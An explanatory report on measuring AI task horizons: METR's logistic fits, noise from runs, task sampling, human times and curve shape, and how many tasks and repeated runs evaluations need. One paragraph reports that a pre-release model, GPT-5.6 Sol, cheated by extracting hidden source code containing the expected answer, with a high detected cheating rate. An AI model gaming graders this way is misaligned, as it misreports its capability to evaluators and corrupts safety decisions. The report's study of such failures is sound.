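# Extrapolating task horizons and benchmark noise in forecasts of AI capability

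## What a task horizon measures and where noise enters

A task horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled human needs for it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Forecasters extend this trend to estimate what AI models will be able to do in later years.

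A forecaster who does this starts with a current horizon of some hours and an uncertain growth rate, and faces a decision that depends on the horizon in a year or two. Many AI developers, for example, have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities, so they need to know roughly when a given capability will arrive. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and continuing that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recounts that she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval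 from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval runs from close to the previous record to far above Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year. She concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

### Human time, horizons and doubling time

Human time is the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. To measure it, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

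Their task set, TH1, had 170 tasks. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes a human three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR introduced a third set, TH2, in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

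Each AI model attempts each task several times, inside software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current measurements, reports six. A program scores the result. If the score is continuous, METR converts it to a pass or a fail using a threshold that represents human performance.

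The success curve gives a model's probability of success as a function of human time, and it falls as human time grows. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the human time at which it equals 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The doubling time is the calendar time the best measured horizon takes to double, which was about seven months in their data for 2019 to 2025.

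A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take humans, not how long the AI works. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans do, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a fraction of two hours. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

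The scale also depends on which humans METR times. Its contractors start a task without knowing the project, much like a new employee. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI models on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon measured in contractor hours therefore represents far less working time for an experienced employee.

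Some forecasts use an index that isn't measured in human time. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, which METR used in a study of the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Forecasters can use such an index to detect a change of pace, but to estimate the length of task a model can complete, they still need to convert the score into human time.

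### Reading a horizon off the success curve

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way of writing it is:

log(p/(1−p)) = a − b log2(t)

Here t is the human time of a task, in minutes, and p is the model's probability of success at it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1−p). The slope b is the amount the log-odds fall each time t doubles, since each doubling raises log2(t) by one. The constant a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, for which log2(t) is zero.

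At the 50% horizon, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log2(t) = a/b and the horizon is 2 to the power a/b. If the fit gives a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, then a/b is 7 and the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so log2(t) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6, or about 4.7. The 80% horizon is therefore about 26 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same model would succeed about 35% of the time on a 256-minute task, which is twice the 50% horizon. A smaller b would flatten the curve and move the two horizons further apart.

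*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes this fit as almost the two-parameter logistic model that educational testers have used since the 1960s. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas a standard test model infers each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. METR can therefore express the horizon in units of time, but any error in the human times directly affects the horizon estimate.

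Any such fit needs tasks on both sides of the horizon. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimates a model's ability using easy tasks that it solves and hard ones that it doesn't. A test reaches its ceiling when the model fails too few tasks to set an upper limit on its horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, which is why its interval extends to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

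### Five places where noise enters

Run noise is the variation between repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. A model with a 70% chance of solving a task will pass all eight of eight runs about 6% of the time, and four or fewer about 19% of the time. Adding runs or tasks reduces this noise because the luck averages out. In its announcement of TH1.1, METR (2026) reported new measurements of five models on the old TH1 tasks after a change of evaluation software. The horizon of Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These differences combine run noise with the effect of the new software, yet they are small compared with the published interval for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, which ran from about 2 to 21 hours.

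Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks. Task-sampling noise arises because the test includes only some of the possible tasks, and tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. Adding tasks can reduce this noise, provided they are not near-copies of one another, but repeating the same tasks cannot, because it gives no information about tasks outside the set. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calls the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty and estimates that its effect is often a factor of two in either direction. For example, leaving out the roughly 15% of TH1.1 tasks that are public cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. METR found no sign that it had memorised them.

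This noise affects the estimated growth rate less than it affects any single model's horizon. If a task set happens to contain easy tasks, every model tested on it looks better, and an error that moves all the horizons by about the same factor leaves the doubling time nearly unchanged. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in their trend than in the horizon of any particular model. But changing the tasks can also affect models differently. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the measured growth became faster. METR thought it likely that the added tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Adding tasks makes an estimate more precise only for the kind of work the tasks are drawn from. Nine months after the original paper, METR noted that the horizon for operating a computer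 by sight is 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizon for software.

Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, and their times are mostly estimates. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 had timed human attempts. Running the models more times does not reduce the noise in human times. Adding tasks partly averages out random errors but does not remove bias. There is reason to expect bias because the tasks with the highest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of such models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out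 any reduction from zero to 60%. The remedy is more timed attempts by humans and consistent conventions for combining them. Using the arithmetic mean of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would by itself raise the average times by about 25%.

Scoring can go wrong when a grading program contains an error or when a model passes without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) encountered the second problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same software harness, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. Adding runs or tasks does not fix this problem, because a model that exploits graders will keep doing so. Better graders and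 human review of suspicious runs help. METR flags runs using keyword searches and language models, and several people then check them. In preparing TH1.1, it also removed 15 tasks and revised others, generally because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or opportunities to cheat.

The choice of statistical model adds uncertainty even when every score and human time is correct. The logistic curve is one of several shapes that fit the data reasonably well, and for Opus 4.6 METR found that the alternatives changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. More runs do not settle which curve is right, and more tasks would narrow the gap only if they were at lengths where the curves disagree. Mistakes in the fitting procedure can also distort the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected one that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up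 to a quarter.

METR's published intervals cover only part of the uncertainty in a task horizon. METR computes them with a hierarchical bootstrap, which randomly resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs from the existing data, and refits the curve each time. The intervals therefore reflect run noise and task-sampling noise, but not errors in human times, scoring or the shape of the curve. A forecaster who treats them as the whole uncertainty will be overconfident.

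### Noise in the measurement and unreliability in the model

A wide interval around a horizon reflects uncertainty in the measurement, and more or better data can narrow it. The 50% success rate is a property of the model, so even if METR had unlimited tasks and runs and could measure a two-hour horizon to the minute, the model would still fail half of its attempts at two-hour tasks.

Those failures are spread unevenly across tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating an attempt would help only on the tasks with mixed results. A narrower interval around the 50% horizon is of little use for work that needs a success rate of 98% or more.

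Model unreliability and errors in recorded task times can be hard to separate in a fitted curve. If a task with a recorded human time of 30 minutes really takes three hours, a model's failure at it looks like unreliability on short tasks. Such errors flatten the success curve and lower the 80% horizon. METR suggests that correcting for them should perhaps raise 80% horizons by about 20%, with great uncertainty. A forecaster who treats the slope as a measure of reliability alone will therefore tend to underestimate the models' reliability.

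Someone in Cotra's position has to decide how to project the horizon, knowing that shared errors largely cancel out of the growth rate but other errors do not. They also have to decide how to project the noise, since the newest models are closest to the ceiling and the interval around next year's measurement may be wider than this year's. And they have to decide how much evaluation is enough, when METR already needs about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks for each model, and the long tasks that would help most are the most expensive to time with humans.

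## Estimating one model's horizon from its successes and failures

### From runs to an interval

An estimate starts from a table with one row per run, listing the AI model, the task, the task's human time and whether the run passed. The 228 tasks of TH1.1 come from three collections. SWAA supplies 66 tasks that take a human between a second and a minute, HCAST supplies 157 that fill most of the range from a minute to 16 hours, and RE-Bench supplies five long machine-learning tasks. Many of the tasks are similar, so METR groups them into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR found that leaving out the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

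METR then looks for the values of a and b, the two constants of the success curve, that make the observed results most probable. It does this by maximising the weighted log-likelihood:

sum over tasks of w × [s log(p) + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Here w is the task's weight, s is the share of its runs that the model passed, and p is the probability of success that the curve assigns to the task based on its human time. Each AI model has its own a and b, so one model's results don't affect another's curve.

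Inverting the curve at 50% and at 80% then gives the two horizons. Both horizons depend on the same two constants, and their ratio depends only on b, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, which it passes perhaps 20% of the time, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. METR described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and said that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had wanted a method people could easily understand.

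METR calculates a confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many altered copies of the data. For each copy, it draws task families at random from the roughly 80 available, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It redraws the tasks within each family and the runs within each task in the same way, recomputes the weights, and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the confidence interval. The procedure starts with whole families because a model that passes one task in a family tends to pass the others. Redrawing tasks one by one would treat closely related tasks as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

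With 80 families, a given family is missing from about 37% of the copies. If a model's horizon depends heavily on one family of long tasks, it will therefore vary a lot from copy to copy. METR also runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model. Two models' intervals can overlap widely even when one model is clearly better, because both intervals include the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen, even though both models were tested on the same tasks.

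### How a few tasks can move the answer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in METR's first results, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, yet it passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours. In the December 2025 LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, the user shash42 traced the mismatch to the tasks of two to four hours, none of which the model passed. A logistic curve cannot stay above 50% up to two hours and then drop immediately to zero. The best-fitting curve therefore ran below the observed success rates for tasks between half an hour and two hours, and crossed 50% just short of one hour.

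TH1 had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and most of them were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been wary of training its models on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, the 59-minute figure partly reflects the model's weakness in cybersecurity and would have been higher with tasks from other subjects.

The post mainly objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, through which the best models' horizons moved in 2025. Passing one or two more of these tasks could raise a model's horizon significantly. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks were also public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, with or without intending to influence the measurement.

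The time humans need for the tasks ranges from one second to 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings. If tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, a model would double its horizon by passing roughly another 6% of the tasks, or 10 to 14 in sets of the size METR uses. Actual scores are consistent with this estimate. One commenter on the post noted that Opus 4.5 scored 75% overall, against 70% for GPT-5 and 66% for o3, and that its horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

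METR staff replied in personal comments. One of the original paper's authors disagreed with parts of the post but agreed that the limited number and distribution of tasks were among the main reasons for caution. Another employee disputed a separate claim that the exponential trend is a product of the logistic curve, and showed that a cruder curve also produced an exponential trend. A further commenter had estimated each horizon using only tasks of nearby lengths. The trend was similar, but the intervals were wider because this method leaves out the much shorter and longer tasks that a logistic curve uses to help locate the 50% point.

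The objection is therefore strongest against conclusions drawn from a single horizon, or from the difference between the horizons of two successive models. The 14 tasks were not the only evidence for a horizon of two hours, but using the other evidence requires an assumption about the curve's shape. With more tasks in the relevant range, the estimate would depend less on that assumption. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more when it released TH1.1 the following month, but adding tasks is slow. According to a reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, collecting the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years and was still incomplete.

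Results on tasks much shorter or longer than a model's horizon can also distort the estimate. The log-likelihood penalises a failure ten times as heavily where the curve predicts 99.9% success as where it predicts 50%. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fit accommodates those failures by flattening the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be much steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. Opus 4.6 was the closest to the upper end of the task set, and with no tasks over 30 hours, there was little data to constrain its curve at long task lengths.

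The public machine-learning tasks that added almost five hours to the same model's horizon came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs on four of the five tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every run on three of those four and 86% of its runs on the fourth.

### The regularisation mistake and METR's table of errors

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a regularisation term that it should not have. Regularisation penalises large coefficients so that a fit does not follow noise too closely. METR's code multiplied the log-likelihood by 10 and then subtracted the square of the slope, which made the fitted curve flatter than the one that best matched the data.

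The effect on a model's 50% horizon depended on how many of the tasks the model passed. A strong model passes most of them, so its results mainly determine the upper part of its curve. If the curve is too flat, it falls too slowly from there, which makes the 50% horizon too long. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its results mainly determine the lower part of its curve, and the same flattening makes its 50% horizon too short. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models. METR fixed the problem by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models.

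The mistake made recent progress look faster than the data justified, since it pushed strong and weak models in opposite directions. It was still small beside the other uncertainties that METR listed in the same note:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the set contains | Often a factor of two either way | No separate figure |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
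| Excluding public tasks | Usually within 5–10%; down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly down for recent models |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps down 30% for the best models (range 0–60%) | Perhaps up 20% (range 0–50%) |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear, but probably within the published interval | Unclear |

The published intervals are designed to cover the first row. Most of the other corrections lower the 50% horizon of the newest models, so the central estimates for those models are more likely to be too high than too low.

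The 80% figures are harder to correct with confidence. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed TH1.1 with a Bayesian item-response model and concluded that the 80% figures were off by an order of magnitude, whereas METR found a factor of two when it tried other curves. This gap is a reason not to base a forecast on an 80% horizon from a single analysis.

### Four ways to fit the same results

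METR tested its alternative curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model evidently added more noise than information. Flexible curves with no fixed formula, fitted separately to each model, did not predict better than the shared-slope curve.

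Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, continued from there. They are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, and they refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They compared four specifications:

1. **Separate slopes.** This is METR's published method, in which each AI model has its own a and b.
2. **Shared slope.** Each AI model has its own a, but all have the same b. The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is then the same for every model, old or new, which is a strong assumption about reliability.
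3. **Shared spline.** The log-odds are a − b f(log2(t)), where f is a smooth function that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but can never fall. All the AI models share f, which converts human time into difficulty for an AI.
4. **Item-response model.** Each task has its own difficulty, equal to f(log2(t)) plus a deviation for its family and another for the task itself. Two 30-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have.

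The item-response model also gives less weight to extra runs when a model has attempted a task many times, because repeated runs are not independent. If they were, the shared-slope curve would imply that a model's runs on a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Repeated runs therefore add less information than their number suggests, which affects how many are worth paying for.

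To compare the specifications, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using a curve fitted to the other four. Two of their four scores, the log score and the Brier score, measure how close the predicted probabilities come to the results. The other two test the horizon estimates directly. At the 50% level, the score penalizes a failed run on a task shorter than the estimated horizon as much as a successful run on a longer one. At the 80% level, it penalizes the failure four times as much as the success. They calculated each score with tasks weighted equally, with families weighted equally, and with METR's square-root compromise, which gave 12 measures.

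The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures. The shared spline and the item-response model both did better than the shared slope on all 12, going by the central estimates. The measures use the same runs and overlap heavily, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Much of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

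For the strongest models, the shared slope, the shared spline and the item-response model gave nearly the same success curve, so a forecaster who starts from the newest horizon can use any of the three. This also suggests that giving each task its own difficulty need not shift 80% horizons by an order of magnitude. Switching from separate slopes to a shared one matters more at the top of the range. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 with a shared slope, compared with 12 hours under the published method.

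### Why equal multiples are not equal gains

Using the spline, Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI models rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a TH1.1 task that takes a human 25 minutes is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which task difficulty matches the model's ability. Where difficulty barely rises with human time, a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way. If difficulty rose a quarter as fast in this flat region as elsewhere, a gain in ability that doubles a horizon elsewhere would multiply it by 16 here, taking it from 2 minutes to 32. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and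 look the same on METR's chart. In Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curves, success rates on tasks of every length differ much less between models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons than they do for comparable jumps elsewhere.

The flat region magnifies errors in the same way. A few lucky passes that would lengthen a horizon by 20% elsewhere could double it there. Some of the new estimates for models in this region fell outside METR's 95% intervals, which assume a straight line.

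METR's horizons can serve as a good index of ability on these tasks even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a model can complete. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability without converting it into human time, and rescaled the result, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. A straight-line fit uses results from the whole range of tasks, so a local flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's numbers are therefore useful as an index for comparing GPT-4-era models, but working out which tasks a model can do requires the conversion to human time, with its kinks.

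The same issue affects extrapolation past the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If it flattened, horizons could rise sharply without much gain in ability, and if it steepened, they could stall while models kept improving. No curve fitted to TH1.1 can show how difficulty changes beyond that range. The analysis also assumes that the tasks represent real work and that their human times are accurate.

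### When the human times are wrong

A task's recorded human time is typically based on about four timed attempts, but for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 it is an expert's estimate. METR has found noise in both kinds of record, but the fit treats them as exact.

METR couldn't remove these errors in the human times, so it estimated their effect by adding more. It multiplied the times by random factors of various sizes, created 200 altered datasets for each size, and refitted the curves. It then extended the relationship between error and horizon backwards to estimate the horizon without error. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes with separate slopes. With a shared slope, the reduction was only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Two other curves gave similar horizons, between about 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 5 minutes.

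This convergence suggests that much of the disagreement between curves came from their different responses to errors in human times. The corrections for curve shape and for human-time error largely remove the same bias, so a forecaster who applied one after the other would overcorrect. The backward extension is also uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it believed the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase.

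*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from 29 November, instead carried the uncertainty in each human time through to the final interval. This made the intervals for model horizons 14% wider. The change is modest because random errors in individual tasks partly cancel, and because task-sampling noise had already made the intervals wide. The author has published the code, practically all of which an AI wrote.

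Errors shared by all the tasks do not cancel out. If every recorded time were half the true time, every horizon would also be half its true value, and the error could not be detected from the slopes or the intervals. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to turn a 12-hour horizon into one of 5 hours or 28. The calculation does not show that such an error exists, but there are grounds for suspecting one. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's results depend on a very small and biased sample of people drawn from its own circle. The choice of people can matter a great deal, since the maintainers of METR's own software were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors.

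One likely source of systematic error is that METR uses only successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes people. A person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that, so leaving out the attempt makes the recorded time too short. METR said in its March note that its analysis did not account for failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler took them into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but METR's correction for random error lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%. If both corrections applied in full to the same model, its horizon would end up between 10% lower and 3% higher. The corrections may not be independent, however, so a reliable answer would require fitting them together. Until someone does that, there is little basis for applying only one of them to a published horizon.

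ErnestScribbler could not test for one further bias. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, which would understate the newest models' horizons more than those of older models. This bias could change the doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler ran. Checking for it requires data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

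## How many tasks and repeated runs a result needs

The amount of testing a result needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Showing that one model did better than another on a particular set of tasks takes only enough runs to average out luck. Showing that it would also do better on other tasks of the same kind takes enough tasks as well, though testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison easier. A claim about a level, such as a 50% horizon of four hours, doesn't have that advantage, because any peculiarity in the choice of tasks shifts the estimate directly. A claim of 99% reliability needs the most evidence, because it concerns failures so rare that a small test may not contain any.

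### The two parts of the variance

Suppose a test has P tasks and a model attempts each one R times. The model's probability p of passing a run differs from task to task. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of p across tasks. The within-task variance, W, is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail run.

Take one task at random and average the model's R runs on it. That average can miss the model's true mean success rate because the task is unusually easy or hard, which contributes B, or because the runs were lucky or unlucky, which contributes W/R. Averaging over P independent tasks divides the sum by P:

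variance of the mean score = (B + W/R) / P

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Extra runs reduce only W/R, so the task-sampling noise, B/P, remains even with unlimited runs. Extra tasks reduce both parts.

If a tester cares only about the tasks in the set, B drops out and the variance is W/(RP). A company that wants to automate 50 recurring jobs and has put all 50 in its test is in this position, but a forecaster almost never is.

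P should count independent tasks, so it is smaller than 228 for TH1.1, which contains families of similar tasks. The formula also leaves out some sources of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a longer decomposition with terms for the prompt's wording and for the wording's interactions with the task, the model and the sampling settings. If a tester uses one wording throughout, adding tasks or runs does not change that wording's overall effect on the score.

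### How much repetition helped on one coding test

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured B and W for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's own judge scored all 15,840 runs.

Going from one run per task to unlimited runs divides the variance by 1 + W/B. Zhou and colleagues call this factor a variance ceiling, but this report calls it the repetition limit to avoid confusion with the ceiling of a test that has become too easy. Its median was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. Because interval width depends on the square root of the variance, even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and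 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. The reduction is small because on about 80% of the problems a model passed either all five runs or none.

A tester who overlooks this can misjudge the uncertainty. Treating one model's 495 runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

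With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard did not differ significantly at the 95% level. The gaps in those pairs ranged from under 1 point to 5.5, while the other three pairs were 7 to 8 points apart. Most differences of a few points on such a leaderboard are therefore too small to rely on, even with five attempts per model at every problem.

These numbers apply to one benchmark. Zhou and colleagues ran most of the models at a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for how randomly a model chooses its words. Higher temperatures would probably increase W. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher repetition limit. The models wrote a single answer without using tools, and Zhou and colleagues warn that tasks with many steps need separate treatment. They recommend that other testers estimate their own B and W from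 a pilot of two or three runs per task.

### The best number of runs

Whether repetition is worthwhile also depends on what a new task costs. For a fixed budget, the number of tasks a tester can afford is the budget divided by (task cost + R × run cost). The variance is therefore proportional to (B + W/R) × (task cost + R × run cost). Multiplied out, this has one term that grows with R and one that shrinks with it, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal:

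best R = √[(W/B) × (task cost / run cost)]

If new tasks cost nothing, the formula gives a value below one, so the tester should run each task once and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks. Repeated runs are worthwhile when new tasks are expensive.

B and W always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate, so they add up to 0.25 for a model that passes half of its runs on average. If the tasks have Zhou and colleagues' median repetition limit of 1.34, W is 0.34 times B, which makes B about 0.187 and W about 0.063.

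| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 4.4 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

Doubling the number of tasks reduces the error far more than any amount of repetition and takes a quarter as many runs as the second row, but it requires 100 new tasks. If a new task costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is √(0.34 × 100), or about six. With 100 tasks and six runs each, the standard error would be 4.4 points. Spending the same money on 105 tasks with one run each would raise it to 4.9, and spending it on 53 tasks with 100 runs each would raise it to 5.9.

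The best number of runs per task is lower when a tester evaluates several models, because all of them can use the same new task but each needs its own runs. With ten models, each model's share of the cost of adding a task in this example equals the cost of ten runs, and the best number of runs on each task falls to about two per model.

Precision changes little when the number of runs is close to the best value. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if five runs are best at the assumed cost of a problem, and problems turn out to be ten times as expensive, staying with five makes the interval only 1.3% wider than it would be with the best number of runs. If problems turn out to cost a tenth as much, the interval is 9% wider. A stronger reason than precision to always do more than one run is that B and W cannot be separated with only one.

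### Comparing two models on the same tasks

To rank two models, a tester can apply the variance formula to the difference between their results on each task. Tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so this difference varies much less from task to task than either model's score does, and B shrinks. W grows because it now includes random variation from both models' runs. Repeated runs are therefore much more useful for ranking two models than for measuring one model's score.

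In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeded task-sampling noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of the standard error from the runs, which implies a repetition limit above five. Wang's other example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If a tester treats two models' scores as unrelated and runs each problem once, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

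Wang's result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' low limits because it concerns differences between scores, while their limits apply to the scores themselves. The main source of noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do, Wang found that most of the noise came from repeated runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from task sampling at 0.2.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected a larger dataset on repeated runs for agents, which use tools over many steps. It contains 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They tested three models in two kinds of agent software at two temperature settings, and ran each combination on the full set ten times. The gap between a combination's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation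 was 1.5 points. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the 5% level takes about 15.7 × (standard deviation / d)² runs per agent. With the median standard deviation, that is nine runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

Those numbers apply only to a comparison on the same 500 issues, because the standard deviation between repeated runs does not include task-sampling noise. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working at a command line, for basing confidence intervals on run noise alone. With 36 runs, a tester could show that one agent is a point better on SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether it is better at repairing software in general.

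METR sees little point in asking whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous record. It considers the error bars for comparisons between models only "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

### Long tasks

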